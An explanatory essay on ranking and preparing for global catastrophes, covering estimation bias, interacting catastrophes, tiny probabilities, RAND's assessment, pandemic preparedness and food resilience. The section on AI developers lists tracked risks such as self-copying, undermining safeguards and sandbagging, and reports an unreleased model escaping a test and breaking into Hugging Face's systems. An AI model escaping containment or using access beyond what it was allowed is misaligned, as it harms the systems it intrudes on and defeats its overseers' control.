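If all the estimates are equally uncertain, shrinking them toward the average leaves their order unchanged and narrows the gaps, so the planner spreads money more evenly. If some estimates are more precise than others, shrinking can change the order. Suppose the true probabilities typically vary by a factor of 10. A precise estimate of 20 times the average, perhaps for an asteroid, would shrink only to about 19 times the average, while a rough estimate of 100 times the average, perhaps for an engineered virus, would shrink to 10 times.

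The last column of the table shows how much a planner can underestimate an exceptional hazard. If a hazard is 1,000 times as likely as the average and analysts estimate its probability correctly, a planner who expects a spread of 3 will still treat it as only four times as likely as the average. This happens because the formula assumes that the true probabilities follow a bell curve, in which such exceptions are extremely rare.

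A planner could instead assume that 19 hazards in 20 are ordinary and that one in 20 is exceptional, meaning 1,000 times as likely as the others. A hazard estimated at 1,000 times the ordinary level would then have an 83% chance of being exceptional. One estimated at 74 times would have only a 14% chance, but its expected probability would still be about 140 times the ordinary level, higher than the estimate itself. Whether to lower a high estimate therefore depends on what the planner believes about exceptional hazards, and twenty uncertain estimates are weak evidence for those beliefs.

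Planners can partly learn the right amount of shrinkage from the estimates themselves, using hierarchical Bayesian analysis. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a similar paper, notes that both papers took this approach. If the estimates vary little more than they would from error alone, the hazards are probably similar. But planners need to know the typical size of the errors, which nobody has measured for events that have never happened.

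### Research that could change the ranking

A planner can pay for a better estimate instead of adjusting a doubtful one. Suppose the planner can fund only one of two programmes. Programme A would save 1,000 lives. Programme B has a 20% chance of saving 3,000 and an 80% chance of saving 250, for an average of 800. Without more information, the planner should choose A.

A study that revealed the truth about B would lead the planner to switch in the 20% of cases where B is better:

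0.2 × 3,000 + 0.8 × 1,000 = 1,400

The study is therefore worth 400 lives, even though it saves nobody directly. A less reliable study, which gives the right answer 80% of the time whichever way the truth lies, would favour B in 32% of cases. B would then save 1,625 lives on average, and the planner's expected total would be

0.32 × 1,625 + 0.68 × 1,000 = 1,200

That study is worth 200 lives. But if B could save at most 900 lives, no study of it could improve this decision, because the planner would choose A whatever the result.

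Research is most valuable when a plausible finding would change how money is spent, which is not the case for some very uncertain hazards. Supervolcanic eruptions might turn out to be three times as frequent as geologists think, but this would not affect spending on prevention while nobody knows how to prevent an eruption. It could affect spending on food reserves. The top few hazards in a noisy ranking are usually good candidates for study, because the optimizer's curse makes them likely to be overestimated and they are about to receive the most money. However, a hazard could strike before a study of it is finished.

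### Why catastrophes cannot be assessed one at a time

The analysis so far assumes that each programme's value is independent of the others. In *Averting Catastrophes*, the economists Martin and Pindyck (2015) show that this assumption fails when the catastrophes, or the measures against them, are large enough to change how rich a society is. They measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe as the largest share of its consumption that society would permanently give up to avert it, and the cost as the share it would actually have to give up. A project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test if its benefit exceeds its cost.

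In the simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to strike at a future date, and each would halve consumption. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption both today and at that date. Society would pay up to 40% to avert one of them, so averting either one alone is worth the cost. But averting both would leave people with only 42% of their consumption. A standard welfare formula, in which a loss reduces welfare more the poorer people already are, gives −5 if society averts neither, −4.62 if it averts one and −4.73 if it averts both. Society therefore does best to avert exactly one, even though the two catastrophes are identical.

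The threat of a second catastrophe can also make averting the first more valuable. If there were only one catastrophe, society would pay at most 33% to avert it. The prospect of a second makes people expect to be poorer, so protecting what they will have left is worth more to them. A study of climate change alone, for example, can undervalue action on it by ignoring pandemics and wars.

With several catastrophes, the best set is the one that maximises

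(1 + sum of the benefits) ÷ product of (1 + cost) for each catastrophe averted

Martin and Pindyck convert benefits and costs into units of welfare. In another of their examples, averting the first catastrophe has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, which corresponds to giving up a third of consumption. Averting either of the other two has a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25, which corresponds to giving up a fifth.

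| Catastrophes averted | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 1.6 ÷ 1.25 | 1.28 |
| First only | 2 ÷ 1.5 | 1.33 |
| First and second | 2.6 ÷ 1.875 | 1.39 |
| All three | 3.2 ÷ 2.344 | 1.37 |
| Second and third | 2.2 ÷ 1.5625 | 1.41 |

A planner who could avert only one hazard should choose the first. But the best set of hazards to avert excludes it, even though the benefit of averting it is twice the cost. A planner who works down the list one hazard at a time would avert the first and second, then stop, and miss the better combination. Fifty hazards can be combined in more than a quadrillion ways. The search is much easier if planners can buy any fraction of a reduction at a proportionate price, because the same hurdle then applies to every hazard.

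Martin and Pindyck also assessed seven real threats, using inputs they stress are speculative. Averting any one of these threats alone passes a cost-benefit test. But when η, which measures how strongly people dislike risk, is 2, society should avert all of them except earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. When η is 4, it should avert the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. The result for climate changes because they assumed that a climate catastrophe was unlikely but would cut consumption by a fifth, and greater dislike of risk gives more weight to rare, severe losses.

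The result also depends on assumptions about welfare. The ordinary test works if η is 1. It also works if benefits and costs both change the growth rate of consumption instead of its level, though Martin and Pindyck find that a less reasonable way to model costs. The interaction hardly matters when benefits far exceed costs. Once society has decided to avert a catastrophe with a benefit of 1, a second is worth averting only if its benefit is more than twice its cost, and a cheap measure that returns ten times its cost easily meets that test. The warning applies mainly to programmes that would take several per cent of national income, or to long lists of smaller ones that add up to as much.

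### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

The expected-loss rule has an awkward consequence when the stakes have no limit. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an unarmed mugger who asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to use magic to repay him with an astronomical reward the next day. Pascal does not believe him, but the mugger can always name a reward large enough to outweigh Pascal's doubts. Because Pascal follows expected value, he hands over the wallet.

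Hazards raise the same problem if the loss includes everyone who might live in the future. Someone who thinks extinction would prevent 10^16 future lives should value a one-in-a-trillion cut in its probability at 10,000 lives. They should therefore prefer that cut to saving 5,000 people for certain, even though nobody could check whether the probability had fallen.

One response is to ignore any probability below some cut-off. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, and British officials used 1 in 100,000 for their 2019 risk assessment. But the result depends on how people group the risks. A thousand separate hazards, each with a one-in-a-million chance, would all fall below the British threshold, although together they have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Applying the cut-off to the total avoids this problem, but somebody must then decide which hazards to include.

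Another response is to put a ceiling on value, so beyond some point extra lives add almost nothing. This defeats the mugger, but anyone who accepts it must sometimes refuse a slightly riskier option that would save vastly more people. A third response is to assign lower probabilities to larger promises. A mugger who offers ten times as much may be less than a tenth as likely to deliver, just as an extreme estimate on a list of risks is more likely to be a mistake. This works against empty promises but is harder to justify for a hazard with a known physical mechanism.

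Some philosophers accept the conclusion because the alternatives also have drawbacks. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2024), Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas consider a series of trades. Each trade slightly lowers the chance of a good outcome but makes that outcome far better, so each looks like an improvement. If every trade cuts the chance by 1%, 2,000 trades reduce a near-certainty to a chance of about 2 in a billion. Anyone who thinks the final gamble is worse than the starting point has to reject one of the trades or deny that a series of improvements makes things better overall.

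The dispute affects fewer decisions about catastrophes than it may seem to. Even the superforecasters' 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 is above any cut-off mentioned here, but the difference one project makes is usually tiny. Suppose a $1 million project cuts the chance of extinction by one in a billion. With 8 billion people alive, it would save eight expected lives at a cost of $125,000 each, without counting future people. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* counts future lives over millions of years, but also cites Shulman and Thornley, who argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on these risks.

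Particle colliders come closer to Pascal's problem, although there the chance of a flawed safety argument matters more than the tiny reported figure.

### An American assessment without a ranking

The United States Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022. According to *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024), the Act defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide. It required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal emergency agency, to coordinate an assessment of such risks over the next thirty years and use it to develop strategies. RAND carried out the assessment, which covers six hazards.

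| Hazard | What RAND reported about likelihood | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling |
| Asteroid 3 km wide | Once in about 10 million years | Geological record and telescope surveys |
| Nuclear war | From negligible to over 80% this century | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
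| Severe pandemic | No single figure | Strong that natural pandemics will increase, little on laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens |
| Supervolcano | Once in about 15,000 years | Clear record of eruptions, with gaps |

Willis and colleagues described how each of the six catastrophes could unfold, what it would do to lives, ecosystems, societies and human capabilities, and where somebody could intervene. They did not compare the six by probability times harm because they thought no available method would produce a probability for several of them that deserved much confidence. They also argued that a single scale would hide more than it revealed, because the estimates for asteroids and for AI come from such different kinds of evidence. They placed the hazards on a chart by geographic reach and quality of evidence, and recommended plans for those with adequate evidence and more research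 to reduce the uncertainty about the rest.

This avoids false precision, but FEMA still has to divide its budget, and any division implies a judgement about which risks matter more. There is also a danger that only well-studied hazards will get plans, while the others just get more research. Willis and colleagues point out that low confidence in an estimate does not mean a low probability, and warn against looking for solutions only where the evidence is good. They also advise governments to adapt their plans to uncertainties that research cannot remove.

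Officials could have made more use of the ranges. Estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century run from almost zero to over 80%, which is too wide a range to use in a ranking. But if a hotline between two governments is worth its cost even at a 1% chance of war, they need to know only whether the chance is at least that high. Martin and Pindyck similarly suggest running their method on a range of inputs to find which ones would change the decision, then aiming research at those.

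### How AI developers choose which risks to track

AI companies face a smaller version of this problem when they decide which dangerous capabilities to test for. OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 and was still applying it in September 2026. The framework addresses severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To become a "Tracked Category", a capability must pose a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (people could not already do as much harm without advanced AI) and either instantaneous or irremediable. It must meet all five criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

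OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists three areas that met its criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It lists five more as "Research Categories", which could pose severe risks but did not yet meet the criteria. These include AI systems that copy themselves, undermine safeguards or deliberately underperform in tests.

The expected-loss rule allows an enormous potential harm to make up for a low probability or poor evidence. OpenAI's criteria do not, because a capability must meet all five to be tracked. The most questionable criterion is that the risk be measurable. A company cannot set a threshold for a capability it has no way to test, but that capability may still be dangerous. OpenAI partly addresses this problem through its Research Categories, which it uses to develop the missing tests.

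The choice of criteria also determines which risks are left out. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it didn't meet the company's criteria, and said other policies would cover it. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets Californian and European rules. This document includes risk tiers for "harmful manipulation", which is related to persuasion, as well as for loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons.

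In 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was already tracking this kind of hazard. But it was not monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI has since required monitoring for its most capable training runs, which takes about 20% more computing, and in August it said it was rewriting its safety framework.

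OpenAI had less firm evidence about another model, Astra, when it decided to act. That summer it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in the framework, for cybersecurity. It paused some of the training while it ran more tests. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold, meaning that with suitable tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance.

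The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this kind of choice an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in ineffective measures, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The expected-loss rule shows how much evidence is enough to justify acting, though it doesn't remove the dilemma. If a year of monitoring costs $1 billion and would prevent a $200 billion disaster, it is worth paying for whenever the chance of that disaster is above 0.5%. At a 2% chance, the monitoring is therefore worth paying for, even though it would prove unnecessary 98 times in 100.

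## Which preparations help whatever the catastrophe turns out to be?

General preparation helps against many hazards, including some that nobody has listed. Stored food, for example, is useful after an earthquake, an epidemic or a war. Specific preparation, such as a spacecraft that deflects asteroids, helps against only one hazard. Planners who can't identify the next catastrophe therefore have a reason to prefer general measures, but these usually do less against any one hazard than a measure designed for it.

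Suppose a specific measure removes 80% of the expected loss from one hazard, and a general measure of equal cost removes 15% of the expected loss from every hazard. If the first hazard makes up a share s of the total expected loss, the specific measure removes 0.8s of that total. It is the better choice only if

0.8s > 0.15, or s > 18.75%

The planner therefore only needs to know whether the share is above about 19%. If there were fifty equally important hazards, each would make up 2% of the total, and the specific measure would remove 1.6% of the total.

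A hazard's share of the total expected loss can be hard to judge, because it depends on the estimates for all the other hazards. In the example of the twenty identical hazards, the estimated probabilities were typically wrong by a factor of ten. If all twenty would do equal harm, each accounts for 5% of the expected loss, but the top-ranked one would typically appear to account for about half. A planner who trusted the ranking would buy the specific measure and remove 4% of the loss instead of 15%.

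An incomplete list also makes each listed hazard's share of expected loss look too large. If influenza makes up 20% of the expected loss from listed hazards, but a fifth of all expected loss comes from hazards nobody has listed, influenza's true share is 16%. The general measure is then the better choice, provided it works equally well against the unlisted hazards.

Few measures help equally against every catastrophe. A measure that cuts losses from pandemics by 30% and does nothing about other hazards cuts total losses by 15% only if pandemics cause half of them. Planners still have to estimate pandemics' share of the total, but this is easier than estimating the share of a single virus.

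### Shared capabilities

All-hazards planning starts from what people will have to do in an emergency, whatever caused it. After a flood, a chemical leak or a terrorist attack, officials may have to warn the public, move people to safety and treat the injured. American emergency managers typically write one basic plan that sets out who is in charge, then add annexes for these shared tasks and supplements for tasks specific to each hazard, such as decontamination after a chemical leak.

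Much of such a plan will still apply in a disaster nobody expected. But planners can't decide how many people they might need to move or treat without imagining particular disasters. Britain's single pandemic scenario gave officials a death toll to plan for, but little reason to build a testing system that could grow quickly.

Disaster researchers also ask why a hazard does as much harm as it does. In the model that Cooke describes in an introduction to their work, risk depends on the hazard, who and what lies in its path (exposure), how easily they come to harm (vulnerability), and what people have and know that helps them cope (capacity). The response can also reduce or increase the harm. In Cooke's example, an earthquake strikes a village with poorly constructed buildings and no warning system, but with skilled people who have lived through disasters before.

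According to Cooke, the outcome usually depends more on vulnerability than on the hazard. Two earthquakes in early 2010 support this. Chile's released about 500 times as much energy as Haiti's but killed about 500 people, while Haiti's killed more than 100,000. Unlike Haiti, Chile had enforced strict building codes. Exposure also differed, because the Haitian earthquake struck close to a crowded capital.

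Reducing vulnerability to one hazard can increase it to another. Many Haitians had built heavy concrete roofs, which stand up well to hurricanes but crushed people in the earthquake. Cooke also warns that the model is not an equation for calculating risk and may not carry over perfectly to global catastrophes. It is most useful for finding places to intervene that a list of hazards would not suggest.

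### Plans that work in many futures

Robust decision making is a method for choosing a plan when nobody can put reliable probabilities on the possible futures. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts it with the usual practice of planning for a single best-estimate future. Analysts run a proposed plan through a computer model under many assumptions and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then revise the plan and test it again until it does acceptably in most of the futures they considered.

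One way to compare plans is by regret, which is how much worse a plan turns out than the best available plan would have in the same future. Suppose three pandemic plans cost the same and would lead to the following numbers of deaths.

| Plan | Influenza | Coronavirus | Another virus | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza drugs and vaccines | 100,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 | 300,000 |
| Coronavirus drugs and vaccines | 400,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 | 300,000 |
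| Adaptable testing and vaccine production | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 |

The adaptable plan has the smallest maximum regret, although it is not the best plan for either influenza or a coronavirus. The influenza plan leads to fewer expected deaths than the adaptable plan only if the next pandemic has more than a two-thirds chance of being influenza. Experts who disagree about the exact chance may still agree that it is below two-thirds, which is enough to choose the adaptable plan.

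*Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to global climate policy and to water planning, where past conditions are becoming a less reliable guide to the future. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) argues that searching for better predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous in such cases.

The method cannot correct for a future that the analysts left out. They could test an influenza plan against thousands of simulated influenza pandemics of varying speed and severity, and wrongly conclude that it was robust because they had not tested it against any other disease. If no plan does acceptably in every future, somebody also has to decide which failures matter most, which is hard to do without judging how likely each one is.

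### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide protection into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from causing extinction. A hazard causes extinction only if it gets through all three, so the probability of extinction is

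p = c · g · e

Here c is the chance that a catastrophe happens, g is the chance that it then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction.

Suppose c is 10%, g is 50% and e is 2%, so their product, p, is 0.1%. Lowering c by one percentage point reduces p by a tenth, but lowering e by one percentage point halves it. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors therefore advise planners to ask which of the three probabilities they can halve the most times. This helps when estimates are poor, because halving any of the three halves p, whatever that probability was originally. Planners who want to compare one hazard with another still need to estimate p for each.

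A large asteroid impact would almost certainly cause a global catastrophe, and there may be little anyone can do to contain the damage after it hits. Money for this hazard should therefore go to finding and deflecting asteroids and to securing food for survivors. When prevention, containment and survival measures each have a decent chance of stopping a hazard, a large budget should cover all three, because the cheapest improvements to any one of them soon run out.

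Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also look for measures that work against whole classes of hazard. Keeping dangerous information away from malicious groups could prevent several kinds of attack. Early detection helps against anything that grows step by step, such as an epidemic. The paper is a framework that doesn't measure how well any layer works, and it leaves out how hazards and layers affect one another.

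### From Disease X to virus families

By 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) had a short list of diseases that urgently needed research, including Ebola, Lassa fever, MERS and SARS. The last entry was "Disease X" (*WHO Releases 2024 Pathogens Prioritization Report*, 2024). The name stands for an unknown pathogen that could cause a serious international epidemic, according to RTTNews' *WHO To Identify Pathogens That Could Cause Future Outbreaks And Pandemics*.

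The entry was a reminder to governments that the list was incomplete. Laboratories cannot make a vaccine against an unknown pathogen, but they can study its likely relatives. Researchers who had worked on MERS already knew which coronavirus protein a vaccine should target and how to stabilise it, which helped them design Covid-19 vaccines very quickly.

In 2024 the WHO applied this idea more widely. Its report *Pathogens Prioritization* describes how more than 200 scientists reviewed 1,652 pathogens in 28 virus families and one group of bacteria. The scientists named "priority pathogens", which they expected to threaten public health, and "prototype pathogens", each of which represents a family, so that research on it may apply to its relatives. They also recommended some research on every family, even those whose pandemic risk seemed low.

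The WHO compares the old approach of focusing on individual pathogens to looking for lost keys under a streetlamp because the light is better there. Researchers know most about pathogens that have already caused outbreaks, but the next pandemic may come from one in a poorly monitored region. Preparing for whole virus families requires less precise prediction, because researchers only have to predict the right family.

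Officials also rehearse for Disease X. In September 2026 more than 120 experts met in Jakarta to practise developing vaccines and other tools against an invented disease, according to *Indonesia steps up Southeast Asia’s outbreak preparedness with pandemic simulation exercise* (2026) by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development.

### The 100 Days Mission

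After Covid-19, governments and health organisations set a goal called the 100 Days Mission. They want to have accurate rapid tests, a first set of treatments, and vaccines ready for large-scale production within 100 days of a pandemic threat being declared.

Reaching that goal would not be enough to stop a fast epidemic. If cases double every five days, one case becomes about a million in 100 days. If contact tracing and isolation slow the doubling to once every twenty days, one case becomes 32 over the same period. A fast vaccine is therefore much more valuable to a country that can already slow the spread of a disease.

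The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS) tracks progress on the 100 Days Mission. Its *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (January 2026) concluded that the target was "not yet achievable in many areas". It found that research funding for priority diseases other than Covid-19 had fallen by 29% in the 2024 financial year, and that only one vaccine candidate, for mpox, had moved into the final stage of trials during the review period. Funding for adaptable technologies, which can serve many diseases, had risen by 21%.

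Four months later, an outbreak of Ebola caused by the Bundibugyo virus tested the system. The Democratic Republic of the Congo declared the outbreak on 15 May 2026. By 29 November the country had recorded 12,366 confirmed cases and 6,082 deaths, making this the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026).

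The WHO's 2024 review had rated the right virus family, Ebola's, as high-risk but had not named the right virus, Bundibugyo. Its priorities within that family were the Zaire and Sudan viruses, with Zaire as the prototype. A licensed vaccine existed for Zaire, but nobody knew whether it would protect people against Bundibugyo.

General preparation saved time. Lurie and Kelland (2026), in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*, report that the Serum Institute of India needed only 14 days to make enough of the active ingredient for the first trials of an Oxford vaccine, which was adapted from the technology behind Oxford's Covid-19 vaccine. Volunteers received the first doses of an experimental vaccine 80 days after the first reported case. That step took more than twice as long in the West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016, although researchers had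 begun work on a Zaire vaccine before it started. Lurie and Kelland work for CEPI, which funded much of this work and was asking for another $128 million, but they admit that the extra speed had not changed the course of the Bundibugyo epidemic.

There was still no approved vaccine at day 100. The Oxford vaccine entered an efficacy trial on 30 November, 199 days after the outbreak was declared. It was the first Bundibugyo vaccine to reach this stage. The same trial had been testing the Zaire vaccine since October, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026).

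In *Known pathogen, unprepared system*, Nuzzo (2026) concludes that preparing for individual pathogens is not enough. Scientists had known about the Bundibugyo virus for nearly two decades and had tests for it, but gaps in the system for using those tests delayed recognition of the outbreak. She recommends adaptable tests for whole virus families, regional laboratories that can sequence genomes, and funding that continues between epidemics.

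Her argument about testing is persuasive, but the vaccines are also evidence for specific preparation. If a Bundibugyo vaccine had already passed its safety trials, doctors could have begun testing its efficacy months earlier. The family approach would have worked better if researchers had taken a vaccine for each dangerous Ebola virus through early trials, instead of focusing so heavily on the Zaire virus.

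### Food without sunlight

A huge volcanic eruption, a large asteroid impact or a nuclear war could ruin harvests around the world by filling the upper atmosphere with particles that block sunlight. A plan for feeding people in those conditions would help after any of the three. It would be especially useful for eruptions, since RAND found no credible way to prevent them.

Storing enough food would be very expensive. A person living on grain alone would need about 0.6 kg a day, so 8 billion people would need about 1.75 billion tonnes a year. The world carries over roughly half that much from one harvest to the next, and the darkness could last several years.

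In *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014), David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce proposed switching to foods that need little sunlight, such as mushrooms grown on dead wood, sugar made from plant fibre, or protein-rich bacteria raised on natural gas. Nobody has tried this on anything like the necessary scale. The industrial methods also need working factories and fuel, so they would be more useful after a distant eruption than after a nuclear war that destroyed much of the world's industry.

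*No Place to Hide* reviews research on seven kinds of hazard, including nuclear war, eruptions, pandemics and cyberattacks, and finds no country resilient against all of them. Australia does well against the widest range, but it would still need international trade. Being isolated and able to grow its own food helps a country against many of the hazards, although isolation also makes it harder to import what it cannot produce.

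Food plans may also be less general than they look. If a nuclear war that darkened the sky had even a 1-in-1,000 chance each year, it would, by RAND's estimates, account for about 94% of the combined probability of such a war, the largest eruptions and the largest asteroid impacts. Most of the plans' value would then depend on whether nuclear war causes a nuclear winter, which is disputed.

### How general measures fail

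A general tool can be too imprecise for a specific emergency. For example, IPPS notes that the approved tests for H5N1 bird flu often detect only influenza A, the broad type that includes H5N1. A doctor who gets a positive result may not know whether the patient has bird flu or a seasonal strain. Written plans can also be too imprecise, such as when they assign somebody to "distribute treatments" for a disease that has none.

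Safeguards can also fail together, as the backup generators did at Fukushima. Pandemic research has a similar weakness because much of it relies on the American government. It was the largest funder for ten of the 13 diseases that IPPS tracked in 2024, and for the adaptable technologies meant to help against unknown ones. In August 2025 an American agency ended 22 projects on mRNA, which can be used to make vaccines against many viruses, so the damage was much broader than if it had cut a programme for one disease.

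Adding safeguards does not always help. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that leave little time to react and whose parts interact in complicated ways. In such a system, a new safety feature is another part that can fail, and it may encourage managers to take more risks. Perrow recommended adding slack so that problems spread more slowly, but Cooke notes that critics have found his theory vague and hard to test.

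One disaster can also remove the protection against another. In 1977 two airliners collided on a runway in Tenerife, in the deadliest accident in aviation history. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that an attack at another airport had diverted planes to Tenerife, and the congestion prevented controllers from keeping taxiing planes off the runway. They also advise against storing the plan for a power cut on a computer.

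### Resilience or anticipation?

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) is a classic case for general preparation. It contrasts anticipation, which means predicting and preventing particular dangers, with resilience, which means coping with dangers after they appear and learning from them. Wealth, knowledge and working institutions help a society cope with almost any danger. Trying to prevent every predicted danger, he argued, wastes resources that could have been used against an unexpected one, because most predicted dangers never materialise.

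Wildavsky also thought that people learn what is safe largely by trial and error. If a government forbids every new technology until somebody proves it harmless, people lose the protection that some of those technologies would have given them. A new drug, for example, may harm some patients and save many more. But he accepted anticipation for dangers that people can predict and know how to prevent.

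Nobody can recover or learn from human extinction, so people have to prevent it the first time it threatens. Wildavsky proposed taking small risks to learn how to avoid big ones. This works for a drug, which doctors can test on a few volunteers, but it would not work for a collider that might destroy the Earth, because that accident has no small version that people could survive and learn from.

Resilience can still lower the risk of extinction while some people remain alive, for instance through shelters and isolated communities that can feed themselves. *Extinction of the human species* argues that a civilisation that handles lesser catastrophes well will also have more resources and better institutions for facing a threat to everyone. Wildavsky's case is therefore strong for most hazards but a poor guide for the few that might kill everyone at once.

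The choice between specific and general measures can also depend on how bad people think extinction would be. If 100 hazards are equally likely, and one would do 100 times as much harm as any other because it would end humanity, that hazard makes up about half of the total expected loss. This is above the 19% at which the specific measure becomes the better choice. If extinction were only ten times as bad, the share would be about 9%, and the general measure would be better.
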